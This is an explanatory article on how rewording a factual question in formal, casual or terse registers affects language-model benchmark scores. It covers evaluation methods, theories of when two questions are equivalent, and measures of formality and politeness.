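# How the wording and register of a question affect language-model answers

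## How a model is asked a factual question and how its answer is marked

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Many people now use these models to look up facts. To measure how often the answers are right, researchers ask a model questions with known answers and count how many it answers correctly. A fixed set of such questions, together with a rule for marking the answers, is called a benchmark.

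The same question can take many forms. Take "What is the capital of Australia?", to which the answer is Canberra:

| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Formal | Could you please inform me which city serves as the capital of Australia? |
| Casual | hey whats the capital of australia again |
| Terse | capital australia |

Someone who knows the answer gives it to all four wordings, but on some questions a language model answers one wording correctly and gets another wrong, even when both ask for the same thing (deciding when they do is harder than it looks). A benchmark normally contains one wording per question, so its score doesn't show how the model would have done on the others.

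### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is the whole text that a model receives. In a multiple-choice test, the Australian question might reach the model like this:

```
The following is a multiple-choice question about geography.
Select the letter of the correct answer (A, B, C or D).

What is the capital of Australia?

A. Sydney
B. Canberra
C. Melbourne
D. Perth

Answer:
```

The line about Australia is the question stem, the four cities are the answer options, and the rest is the instruction template, which stays the same from one question to the next. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about how languages work, uses a similar template. It has another for short answers, which leaves out the options and includes an instruction to reply in one to three words. Some evaluators also put a few solved questions before the real one ("few-shot" prompting, as opposed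 to "zero-shot").

Researchers call a change in a model's results after the prompt is reworded "prompt sensitivity", and they often test it by rewriting the template. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the form of reply they called for. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions, settings and marking fixed and reworded only the question. For example, "What is the capital of France?" might become "Which city is France's capital?" A model's accuracy could stay level under every rewrite of the instructions and still drop when the question is reworded, so researchers can infer little about the effect of rewording questions from tests of templates.

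Even small details of a template can affect a model's score. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on how models split text into units, examines the space after "Answer:" in prompts like the one above. Evaluators can treat that space as the end of the prompt or the start of the answer. Switching from one convention to the other raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 61.5% to 63.9% correct on a widely used benchmark. To isolate the effect of a question's wording, evaluators therefore have to keep the template identical, including its spaces.

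### How the model picks its words

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. Temperatures close to 0 nearly always produce the most probable token, and higher temperatures produce less probable ones more often. Evaluators often use a temperature of 0 for multiple-choice tests, which amounts to greedy decoding. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, used 0.7, which they considered more realistic for chatbots.

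Greedy decoding does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, though in principle it should. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) ran identical questions twice through five models, and 7.5% of the answers flipped. They attribute this to the way the software batches prompts together and the varying order in which the hardware adds numbers. Faghih and colleagues found less of this repeat noise, between 0.2% and 4.9% depending on the model and benchmark. Some answers would therefore change even if the wording stayed the same, and a study that ignores this will overestimate the effect of wording.

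### Ways of marking

An evaluator can mark a model on the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or on the text it writes.

Log-likelihood marking uses the probabilities. The evaluator takes each answer option in turn and computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the prompt. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, gives the usual definition. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made of $\ell$ tokens,

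$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. The model never writes anything.

Scoring options by their total likelihood puts long ones at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one. Suppose the correct answer, "Canberra", splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, while "Sydney" is a single token with probability 0.3. Canberra's product is 0.288, so its log-likelihood is −1.24 against −1.20 for Sydney, and the model gets the question wrong. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens gives −0.41 for Canberra and −1.20 for Sydney, which makes Canberra the model's answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* reports length-normalized scores to reduce this bias. Another correction, among the scoring methods in *How to Evaluate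 When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), compares an option's likelihood after the question with its likelihood after no text, so that Sydney gains no advantage from being a more common word.

Another method takes less computation because it uses only the first token of the reply. When the options are lettered, the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, point out that this can pick the wrong letter, because a reply that opens with "A" may continue as "A possible answer could be C".

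Both methods date from a time when evaluators had few alternatives. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that early general-purpose models followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could not interpret their free text, so it made sense to rank the options by probability. Chat models write readable answers, and *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token choice badly misrepresents them. Probability marking also requires access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind closed models often withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses log-likelihoods for open models and generated text for closed ones, which makes the two sets of scores hard to compare.

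One difficulty in marking a written reply is finding the answer in it. The strictest rule, exact match, requires the whole reply to equal the stored answer, though the evaluator may ignore capitals and punctuation. If the stored answer is "Canberra", the reply "It's Canberra" fails. Most evaluators therefore extract the answer first. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a typical method for multiple-choice questions. A program searches the reply for patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, then a small language model also reads the reply and overrides the program where the two differ.

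An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Canberra", the judge should accept both "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, in the ACT". Hua and colleagues compared their judge's marks with human marks on 600 replies from each of six benchmarks and found close agreement. They also argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid marking, which fails a right answer when the model phrases it differently.

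### The benchmarks and the figures

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on wording.

| Benchmark | What the questions are about | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects, in exam style | One of four options |
| ARC | School science, with an easy part that mostly needs recall and a harder part that needs reasoning | One of several options |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions with a single correct answer | Free text, marked by an LLM judge |
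| TruthfulQA | Matters on which many people hold a false belief | An option or free text |
| SQuAD | A passage from Wikipedia that comes with the question | Words taken from the passage |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems at grade-school level | A number |

SimpleQA tests plain recall, so it is the closest of these benchmarks to asking a model for the capital of Australia. SQuAD tests whether the model can find the answer in a passage it is given, and GSM8K tests calculation, so an effect of wording on either may not carry over to plain recall.

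Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Researchers give differences in accuracy in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 72% is a fall of 8 points, although it is a 10% fall relative to the starting score. A confidence interval gives the range of values compatible with the data after allowing for sampling error. A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true value in about 95% of samples. With 200 questions per benchmark, roughly the number Hu and colleagues use, a score of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. Comparing two wordings of the same questions is more precise, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out.

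### How people phrase their questions

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compare benchmark questions to standardized tests and technical documentation, and doubt that scores on such writing carry over to everyday use. How people write to a model depends a good deal on where they are writing.

The Danish national encyclopedia runs a search service in which a language model answers from the encyclopedia's articles. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examined 1,000 real queries to this service. Their median length was 5.5 words. Keyword-style queries, such as "Menneskets anatomi" ("human anatomy"), made up 40.4%, while 21.0% were well-formed sentences and 29.8% contained a question mark. Model-written questions can be a poor substitute for such queries. When the researchers had a model write natural-sounding questions on the same encyclopedia's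 articles, 97.5% were well-formed and the median length was 14 words.

People tend to type keywords into a search box, though, and seem less likely to do so in a messaging app. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and studied 96 of its users. In a hand-coded sample, over 90% of the typed messages were information-seeking questions, and 58% of those called for factual knowledge. Most messages were well-formed sentences; 11% were lists of keywords and 9% had spelling errors. The sample comes largely from a few people, since 6% of its users sent 80% of the messages.

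The way people phrase prompts also changes over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Direct questions made up just under a third of requests in both years. Requests written as sentence fragments rose from 42 to 89 per thousand prompts, while the share of requests with "please", thanks or other politeness markers fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Only seven prompts in the 2023 sample and eleven in the 2025 sample used what an evaluator would call a template, pairing a question with an instruction such as "Answer in one word."

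Šekrst and Karlić suggest that factual questions are hard to shorten, because a fragment no longer shows that the writer is asking something. The Danish queries make that hard to accept as a general rule. The share of direct questions may have stayed at a third partly because the coding scheme counts a prompt as a direct question only if it is phrased as one; "capital australia" would presumably be counted as a fragment. People chose to share these conversations, so private use may look different. ChatGPT also gained many users between the two years, so the change may come from new users rather than from existing users changing their habits.

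Zhang and Yu (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Mind the Gap*, compared the messages customers send to human agents with those they send to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, with no significant difference in how much information they contained. A language model scored the messages, which were requests for service, so this is only indirect evidence about factual questions. It is consistent with the idea that people are less polite to a machine but still give it the same information.

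Only some of the questions people ask have one right answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 500 real ChatGPT queries, again using a model to label them, and found that 75% had more than one valid answer.

Chang and colleagues came closest to observing how people reword benchmark questions when they put them to a chatbot. They recruited 650 people online, showed them MMLU questions and had them work out the answers with a chatbot, writing whatever they liked. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the person enters a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of people using the model. The two differed by 21 percentage points on average when the model, tested alone, could reply only with a letter, and by 10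 when it could reply freely.

They then picked out conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had answered the full question correctly 50 times out of 50. In 69% of these, the person's opening message was not a near-exact rephrasing of the benchmark question. Often it was a related but different question that left out a figure needed to solve the problem. The model was then answering a different question, so the 69% does not measure sensitivity to wording alone.

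## When two wordings ask the same question

A researcher who rewords a question for a test can end up asking a different one, which is called meaning drift. Some of the people in Chang and colleagues' experiment did this. To spot it, the researcher has to decide what must stay the same between wordings, and there are several things it could be.

### Questions as sets of possible answers

Philosophers distinguish a question from the sentence that expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry describes a common starting point, due to Hamblin: a question sets up a choice among the statements that count as answers to it. Understanding "What is the capital of Australia?" means knowing that "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" are possible answers, whether or not they are true. On this view, two sentences express the same question if they have the same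 possible answers.

It is not always clear what counts as a possible answer to a question. Most theorists would accept "Jimmy Carter was" as the correct answer to "Who was President of the USA in 1978?" and "Gerald Ford was" as an incorrect one. They would not count "Someone over three inches tall was" as an answer at all, although it is true.

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, count only complete answers. Imagine every way the world might be. A question sorts these possible worlds into groups, and two worlds belong together if the question has the same complete answer in both. The worlds where Canberra is the capital form one group, the worlds where Sydney is the capital form another, and so on. The groups cover every world without overlapping, so they form a partition. If $W/Q$ is the partition that question $Q$ makes on the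 set of worlds $W$, then $Q$ entails another question $R$ when every answer to $Q$ implies an answer to $R$:

$$\forall X \in W/Q \;\; \exists Y \in W/R : X \subseteq Y.$$

"On what date did people first land on the Moon?" entails "In what year did people first land on the Moon?", because anyone who knows the date knows the year. The reverse doesn't hold, so replacing "date" with "year" changes the question. Two questions entail each other exactly when they have the same possible answers, so either test can show whether two wordings ask the same question.

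### Where the criteria disagree

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, want their rewordings to be truth-conditionally equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same circumstances. This suits statements, which many benchmark items contain, such as the passages in SQuAD. But a question is neither true nor false, and *Question meaning = resolution conditions* cites detailed arguments against analyzing questions through truth conditions. One way around the problem is to turn each question into a statement by filling in an answer. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra serves as Australia's capital" are true in the same circumstances, and the same holds if another city replaces Canberra in both. This method again compares the questions' possible answers.

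In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) use a more practical test. A rewording passes if a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the rewording alone. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". However, unrelated questions can share an answer. Canberra is both Australia's capital and its largest inland city, so "What is the largest inland city in Australia?" passes as a rewording of "What is the capital of Australia?" The questions are still different, because if Australia moved its capital to Sydney, only the answer about the capital would change.

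Other researchers judge whether two wordings ask the same question by what the asker wants. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, a 2025 paper, aims to keep each question's original intent and reasoning requirements when rewording it. Intent explains why a polite request is a fair rewording of a direct question. Read literally, "Could you tell me which city is Australia's capital?" asks about an ability and could be answered "Yes", but the asker wants the name of the city.

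Considering the reasoning a question requires also fixes a weakness of the partition theory. In every possible world 7 × 8 and 4 × 14 both equal 56, so "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 4 × 14?" each put all the worlds into a single group, and under the theory they are the same question. Groenendijk and Stokhof accept that their analysis inherits the shortcomings of the possible-worlds framework. This shortcoming is serious for a benchmark like GSM8K, because all calculations with the same result would count as the same question.

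The weakness of judging by intent is that the wording may not show it. Someone can type "georgia capital" and mean Tbilisi, and the reader has no way to know.

| Pair of wordings | Same correct reply? | Same possible answers, read literally? | Same intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? / Which city is Australia's capital? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the capital of Australia? / Could you tell me which city is Australia's capital? | Yes, if read as a request | No | Yes |
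| What is the capital of Australia? / What is the largest inland city in Australia? | Yes | No | No |
| What is 7 × 8? / What is 4 × 14? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the door open? / Is the door closed? | No | Yes | Usually |

The last pair shows that two wordings may not be interchangeable even when they have the same possible answers. Both questions divide possible worlds into those where the door is open and those where it is closed, but a stored answer of "yes" to one is wrong for the other. In the 2025 paper, the paraphrasing model is told to avoid negations, presumably to prevent such reversals. In a subtler case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Is the door open or closed?" has the same possible answers as "Is the door open?", but "yes" doesn't answer the first question.

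No single criterion is enough, and Faghih and colleagues combine several. They require two wordings to share their intent, assumptions and answer, with no constraint added or removed, and they also check for entailment in both directions. A definition in the same spirit is that two wordings are equivalent, in a given test, if

- the same replies are correct for both, and would be even if the facts were different, and
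- a competent reader gets the same information from each for working out the answer.

"In a given test" covers the passage, the answer options, the instructions and whatever the reader may take for granted.

This is stricter than the everyday idea of a paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, use "quasi-paraphrase" for sentences that mean approximately the same thing, and list 25 kinds of change that produce them. They tried most kinds on ten sentences each and asked two annotators which results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of the changes that replaced a number with a roughly equal one, as when "at least 23" soldiers becomes "about 25", and 70% of the changes that replaced an action with its likely outcome, a category that includes changing "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube". Either kind of change could alter the correct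 answer to a test question.

### Synonyms, reminders and false assumptions

Replacing a technical term with an everyday word is safe if both refer to the same thing. "Heart attack" can replace "myocardial infarction" in most questions, but "weight" can't replace "mass" in a physics question, because mass is measured in kilograms and weight in newtons. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions, but the article's example is "buy" and "purchase" in a sentence about a house, where no specialist definition matters. The risk is greatest when the question tests the term itself. In one such item, Kostić and colleagues' rewriting model changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities".

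A casual wording can suggest something that the plain question doesn't. "hey whats the capital of australia again" suggests that the asker has come across the answer before. Sauerland and Yatsushiro (2017), in *Remind-Me Presuppositions and Speech-Act Decomposition*, call this a remind-me presupposition. Under their rule, as Tue Trinh gives it in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019), the question with "again" means exactly what the plain question means if the complete answer became common ground at some earlier point. Otherwise its meaning is undefined.

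Taken strictly, the rule would make the casual wording meaningless at the start of a chat, when the user and the model have no shared past. But linguists disagree about whose knowledge matters. *Remind-Me particles across languages* (Lecavelier des Etangs-Levallois, 2025) describes "again" as a sign that the speaker used to know something and forgot it, which can be true of someone talking to a chatbot for the first time. *"Remind-me" presuppositions with iterated Speech Acts* (Hénot-Mortier, 2026) discusses a guest at a reception who ignored the announcement of everyone's names but can still ask "What's your name again?", which favors the common-ground account.

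The dispute hardly matters for a benchmark. The extra assumption is about the asker's past and doesn't help in finding the capital, so the wording counts as equivalent, though a checker who required identical assumptions would have to reject it.

The past tense is riskier. As Trinh notes, "What was your name?" can also be a request for a reminder. But a reader could take "What was the capital of Australia?" as a question about history and answer "Melbourne," which was the seat of government until 1927.

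Assumptions about the subject itself matter more. A question presupposes a statement if it can't have a true answer unless the statement is true. "When did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" presupposes that Sydney became the capital, which is false, so the right response is to correct the mistake. If a benchmark includes the question to test whether models notice the false assumption, the rewording has to keep it. "Did Sydney ever become the capital of Australia?" drops the assumption, so it no longer tests this. The opposite error is to add a false assumption to a sound question, which leaves the model with no true answer.

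A hedge can be harmless, misleading or a change of subject:

- "I'm not sure, but what is the capital of Australia?" changes nothing that matters.
- "I think it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" has the same correct reply but adds a false hint. An experiment could usefully measure the effect of such hints, but it would be measuring more than phrasing.
- "What's supposed to happen if you swallow chewing gum?" may be asking what people believe, while "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" asks what is true. On TruthfulQA, which is about common false beliefs, that difference can reverse the correct answer.

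### Answer options and what may go unsaid

A rewording can also add a clue to the answer. "Which inland city is the capital of Australia?" has the same answer and intent as "What is the capital of Australia?", but if the options are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, the word "inland" rules out all but Canberra, and a model can answer correctly without knowing the capital. The word doesn't help if all the options are inland, as with Canberra, Ballarat, Toowoomba and Alice Springs.

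Thakur and colleagues include a clear giveaway among their examples. The original problem gives the prices of apples and oranges and the number of each that John buys, and asks what he spends. A "programming" version spells out the formula, price times quantity for each fruit, added together. The answer is still $22, but working out the formula was most of the problem. (The model they tested got this version wrong, so a giveaway doesn't always help.)

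How much a wording may leave out depends on what the reader can supply. Groenendijk and Stokhof treat a question as a sign of a gap in the asker's information, and they let the information that the asker already has narrow the partition. If $J$ is the set of worlds compatible with that information, what remains of the question is

$$J/Q = \{X \cap J : X \in W/Q,\; X \cap J \neq \varnothing\}.$$

Two different questions can become the same within $J$. For someone who knows that Australia's parliament meets in the capital, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "In which city does Australia's parliament meet?" ask for the same thing. Someone who doesn't know this can't assume that the answers match, since the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague even though the capital is Amsterdam. An evaluator who swaps one question for the other also tests whether the model knows that Australia's parliament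 meets in the capital.

Answer options, like background knowledge, can supply information that a question leaves out. Suppose someone shortens "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" to "georgia capital", dropping the words that ruled out the US state. If the options are Tbilisi, Yerevan, Baku and Ankara, a reader can still tell that the question is about the country, because Atlanta isn't listed. If Atlanta replaces Ankara, the question has two defensible answers. With no options, the reader has to guess, and "Georgia Capital" is also the name of an investment company. Comparing the two wordings alone therefore can't establish whether the short version is a paraphrase.

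Terse wordings are the most prone to this problem. A formal or casual rewording can keep every detail, but a terse one has to drop something, and the writer may misjudge what the reader can restore. The risk depends on which words are dropped. The question about Australia keeps its meaning without "the" and "of", but removing "the country of" from the question about Georgia may change the answer.

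One of the rewrites tested by Hu and colleagues compressed questions into a concise textbook style, and they identify it as the only one that also risks changing what was asked. It lowered accuracy by 24.1% relative to the original wording, but by 14.9% when they counted only the items that an LLM judge considered to be still the same question. Deleting articles and prepositions lowered accuracy by 0.2% on either count. The gap between 24.1% and 14.9% is only a rough measure of how much changes in meaning contributed to the loss, because the judge can be wrong and the items that survive compression may be easier. Still, without this check, researchers would have attributed the whole loss to terseness.

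Splitting a question into smaller ones can also lose information. Thakur and colleagues show a problem about the total thickness of four books, rewritten as a series of smaller questions. The model Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, and they counted this as a failure. Their paper omits the middle of the rewording, and the part it prints contains none of the measurements. If the full version lacks them as well, Phi-4 was right. A language model had approved the rewordings, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with human ones.

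### Whether perfect synonyms exist

Some linguists doubt that two wordings ever mean exactly the same thing. Bhagat and Hovy quote Clark's view that "Every two forms (in language) contrast in meaning". If Clark is right, every rewording changes the meaning slightly, and no experiment can change the wording alone.

A test doesn't need perfect synonymy, however. The correct answer must stay the same, and the rewording must not remove or add information that bears on it (the "inland" example shows how a rewording can add some). Bhagat and Hovy give the example of a school whose buses "seat" or "cram in" 40 students each. The verbs express different attitudes, but if the question is how many students each bus carries, the answer is 40 with either. They too expect the usefulness of a paraphrase to depend on the application. A researcher studying register wants to vary tone, so removing differences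 in tone would defeat the purpose.

People also seem able to apply the looser standard. Five annotators working for Faghih and colleagues judged whether the two wordings in each of 1,072 pairs "ask the exact same thing", and they agreed with the automatic check on 97–98% of the pairs.

Clark's point still partly holds when a difference in tone also changes what is being asked. Asking how many students a bus can "seat" suggests counting the seats, while asking how many it can "cram in" might include students standing in the aisle.

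## What formal, casual and terse wording are

A register is a way of using language that fits a situation. Matthiessen's *Registerial cartography* quotes the linguist Michael Halliday's distinction between dialect, "variety according to the user", and register, "variety according to use". For example, an Australian teacher might ask the same question in the same dialect but in two registers, writing "Which city serves as the capital of Australia?" in a test for her class and texting "hey whats the capital of australia again" to a friend.

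Linguists in Halliday's tradition describe a situation by its field, tenor and mode. Field is what is going on, including the subject. Tenor is who is taking part and how they relate to each other. Mode is the part that language plays, for example whether people are speaking or writing. Rewording a question keeps the subject the same. Formal and casual wordings differ mainly in tenor, since one suits a stranger and the other a friend. A search query also differs in mode, because people type it into a search engine that they expect to match words.

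Biber and Conrad write in *Register, Genre, and Style* that the features of a register serve a function. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because the speakers are addressing each other. Very few registers have a feature that appears nowhere else. They differ in how often each feature occurs, so it takes several casual features, not just a missing apostrophe, to make a question casual.

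| Feature | Formal | Casual | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "inform", "serves as" | "tell", "is", some slang | Mostly names and key nouns |
| Contractions | Written out ("what is") | "what's" or "whats" | Rare, since there is often no verb |
| Openings and fillers | None, or a courteous request | "hey", "so", "lol" | None |
| Sentence structure | Complete sentence | Complete but loose | Fragment |
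| Casing and punctuation | Standard | Often lower case, with no question mark | Often lower case, with no punctuation |
| Length | Same as the plain wording or longer | About the same as the plain wording | A few words |

Formal and casual are opposite ends of one scale. Terseness is separate from that scale, so a terse question can be formal, like "Capital of Australia:" on a printed form, or casual, like "aussie capital??".

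Vocabulary alone can't identify a register, because many words belong to more than one. "Fire" is an ordinary word in a sentence about London burning and slang in "That movie was straight fire." Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used such words to look for register inside Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. They split its internal activity into about 131,000 features and ranked these by how much more often each was active on slang uses than on literal ones. In one layer, 10 features made the top 100 in English, Hebrew and Russian; when they shuffled the slang and literal labels, fewer than one did on average. Adjusting the shared features changed how formal the model's writing was, even in languages that weren't used to find them. The model therefore seems to have a general representation of informality. Some of the features may instead track praise, which slang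 words like "fire" and "sick" often express.

### Scoring formality

One way to score formality is to count parts of speech. Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, start from the idea that formal language depends little on context. "Canberra" means the same whoever says it, while "I" and "here" do not. They add up the kinds of word that depend less on context and subtract the kinds that depend on it more:

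$$F = \frac{\text{noun} + \text{adjective} + \text{preposition} + \text{article} - \text{pronoun} - \text{verb} - \text{adverb} - \text{interjection} + 100}{2}$$

Each term is the percentage of words in the text that belong to that class. The scores for Dutch texts match intuition, with 38.7 for conversation among women, 52.5 for novels and 68.1 for newspapers.

"What is the capital of Australia?" has six words. Two nouns, an article and a preposition make up 66.7% of them, and a pronoun ("what") and a verb make up 33.3%, so $F = (66.7 - 33.3 + 100)/2 = 66.7$. The same calculation works for the other wordings if "whats" counts as two words, "which" as a pronoun and "please" as an adverb.

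| Wording | Words added | Words subtracted | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital australia | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100 |
| Which city serves as the capital of Australia? | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 75 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 66.7 |
| hey whats the capital of australia again | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50 |
| Could you please inform me which city serves as the capital of Australia? | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 46.2 |

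The formula rates the search query as the most formal wording and the courteous request as the least formal. "Could you please inform me" consists entirely of verbs, pronouns and an adverb, which lower the score. Without that phrase, the same question scores 75. The formula needs a few hundred words to be minimally reliable, so scores for single questions are only illustrations. But more text wouldn't change the ranking, because a thousand keyword queries would also consist mostly of nouns and score close to 100. For short questions, the formula doesn't measure what people usually mean by "formal".

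Researchers can instead ask people to judge formality. Pavlick and Tetreault, in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, collected human judgments of formality in four genres and used them to build a model that predicts it. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, rebuilt that model to pick out informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer forum, and paid people to rewrite them formally. The resulting dataset, GYAFC, has 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences. The model's scores at first correlated only weakly with human ratings of the new sentences (0.38), even though it had been trained on forum posts. Retraining it on ratings from the same subject areas raised the correlation to 0.56.

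In GYAFC, people rewrote informal sentences to make them formal. In a sample of the rewrites, 47% paraphrased a phrase, 46% changed capitals, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded contractions. Average length rose only from 11.9 words to 12.6. The mean formality score rose from −1.06 to 0.12 on a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), so the rewrites were close to neutral on average. By this standard, "What is the capital of Australia?" would be a formal version of "hey whats the capital of australia again".

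Rao and Tetreault removed every question from GYAFC's source material, along with every sentence shorter than five words, which seriously limits its use for research on questions. A formality classifier trained on GYAFC's pairs has therefore had no training examples like "What is the capital of Australia?" or "capital australia". GYAFC remains a standard test of formality rewriting, and *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses a classifier trained on it to check whether a rewrite has reached the right level of formality. Researchers who use such a classifier to check reworded questions should first compare its scores with human ratings of questions.

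Changing a sentence's formality can also change its meaning. *XFORMAL* (2021), a similar dataset in French, Portuguese and Italian, came with sample rewrites for its writers. In one informal sentence, the speaker calls themselves "very dumb in my observation skills". "I do not have good observation skills" is a good rewrite, but a version that adds "I am very unintelligent" is a bad one, because the speaker was only criticizing their powers of observation.

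### Two ways to be terse

People can shorten a question by dropping grammatical words or by compressing its content. For example, "In what year did Australia's parliament first meet in Canberra?" (answer: 1927) can be shortened in either of these ways.

- Dropping grammatical words gives "year australia parliament first meet canberra".
- Compressing the content might give "Year of Australia's first parliament?"

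The version without grammatical words is ungrammatical, but it keeps everything that affects the answer. The compressed version reads as normal English, but its answer is different: 1901, when the parliament first met, in Melbourne.

Grammatical words include articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. A reader can usually restore them from the remaining words, which is why keyword queries like "capital australia" work. But "books by Darwin" and "books about Darwin" both shrink to "darwin books", and removing "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" changes the correct answer. A researcher can deal with such cases by listing words that must stay.

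Shortening a question is harder to control because the writer has to decide which details matter. It does no harm when the words removed are redundant, as when "What is the name of the city that is the capital of Australia?" becomes "Capital of Australia?" But test questions often contain few unnecessary words, and a dropped date, place or condition may have been needed to rule out another answer.

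People drop grammatical words when they type into a search box, while compressed but grammatical phrases are more typical of notes, headings and textbooks. A study that reports an effect of "terse prompts" without specifying which of these two kinds it used is hard to interpret.

### Politeness, dialect, identity and typing errors

Researchers sometimes group register with politeness, dialect, the asker's identity or typing errors. Each of these can change while the register stays the same, so a study that changes them along with register can't show that register caused the result.

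Politeness is the property most easily confused with formality, because both depend on who is talking to whom. Teaching material from Lancaster University illustrates tenor, the relationship between speaker and listener, with "how politely or formally you speak". But a request can be polite and casual ("could u tell me whats the capital of australia pls") or formal and curt ("State the capital of Australia.").

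Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested politeness by putting a sentence or two in front of an unchanged question. A very polite version opened with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They used 50 questions in five tones, then 570 MMLU questions in seven tones, adding flattery and threats. They averaged ten runs on each of four inexpensive models. In their earlier, smaller study, GPT-4o had scored 84.8% on the 50 questions with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. In the new runs, the scores were nearly equal, at 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones.

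On the MMLU questions, the effect of tone depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Lowest to highest, very polite to very rude | Lowest to highest, with flattery and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0–81.3% | 79.3–81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.4–90.3% | 89.4–90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 67.0–73.0% | 60.5–73.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 78.0–82.4% | 71.2–82.4% |

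For the two models with large swings, more than half of the range comes from flattery and threats, which people presumably seldom add to a factual question. The neutral version had no added sentence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of adding any sentence before the question. Because the question itself never changed, the results are little evidence of how rewording it in a formal or casual register would affect the answers.

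Dialect depends on who the speaker is. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues rewrote six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, in 38 varieties of English. Eighteen were regional dialects, such as Irish and Welsh English, and 20 were the English of learners with ten first languages at two skill levels. One language model added the features of each variety one at a time, and another checked after each step that the meaning had not changed. The researchers tested seven models and reported that accuracy fell by up to 46.3 percentage points.

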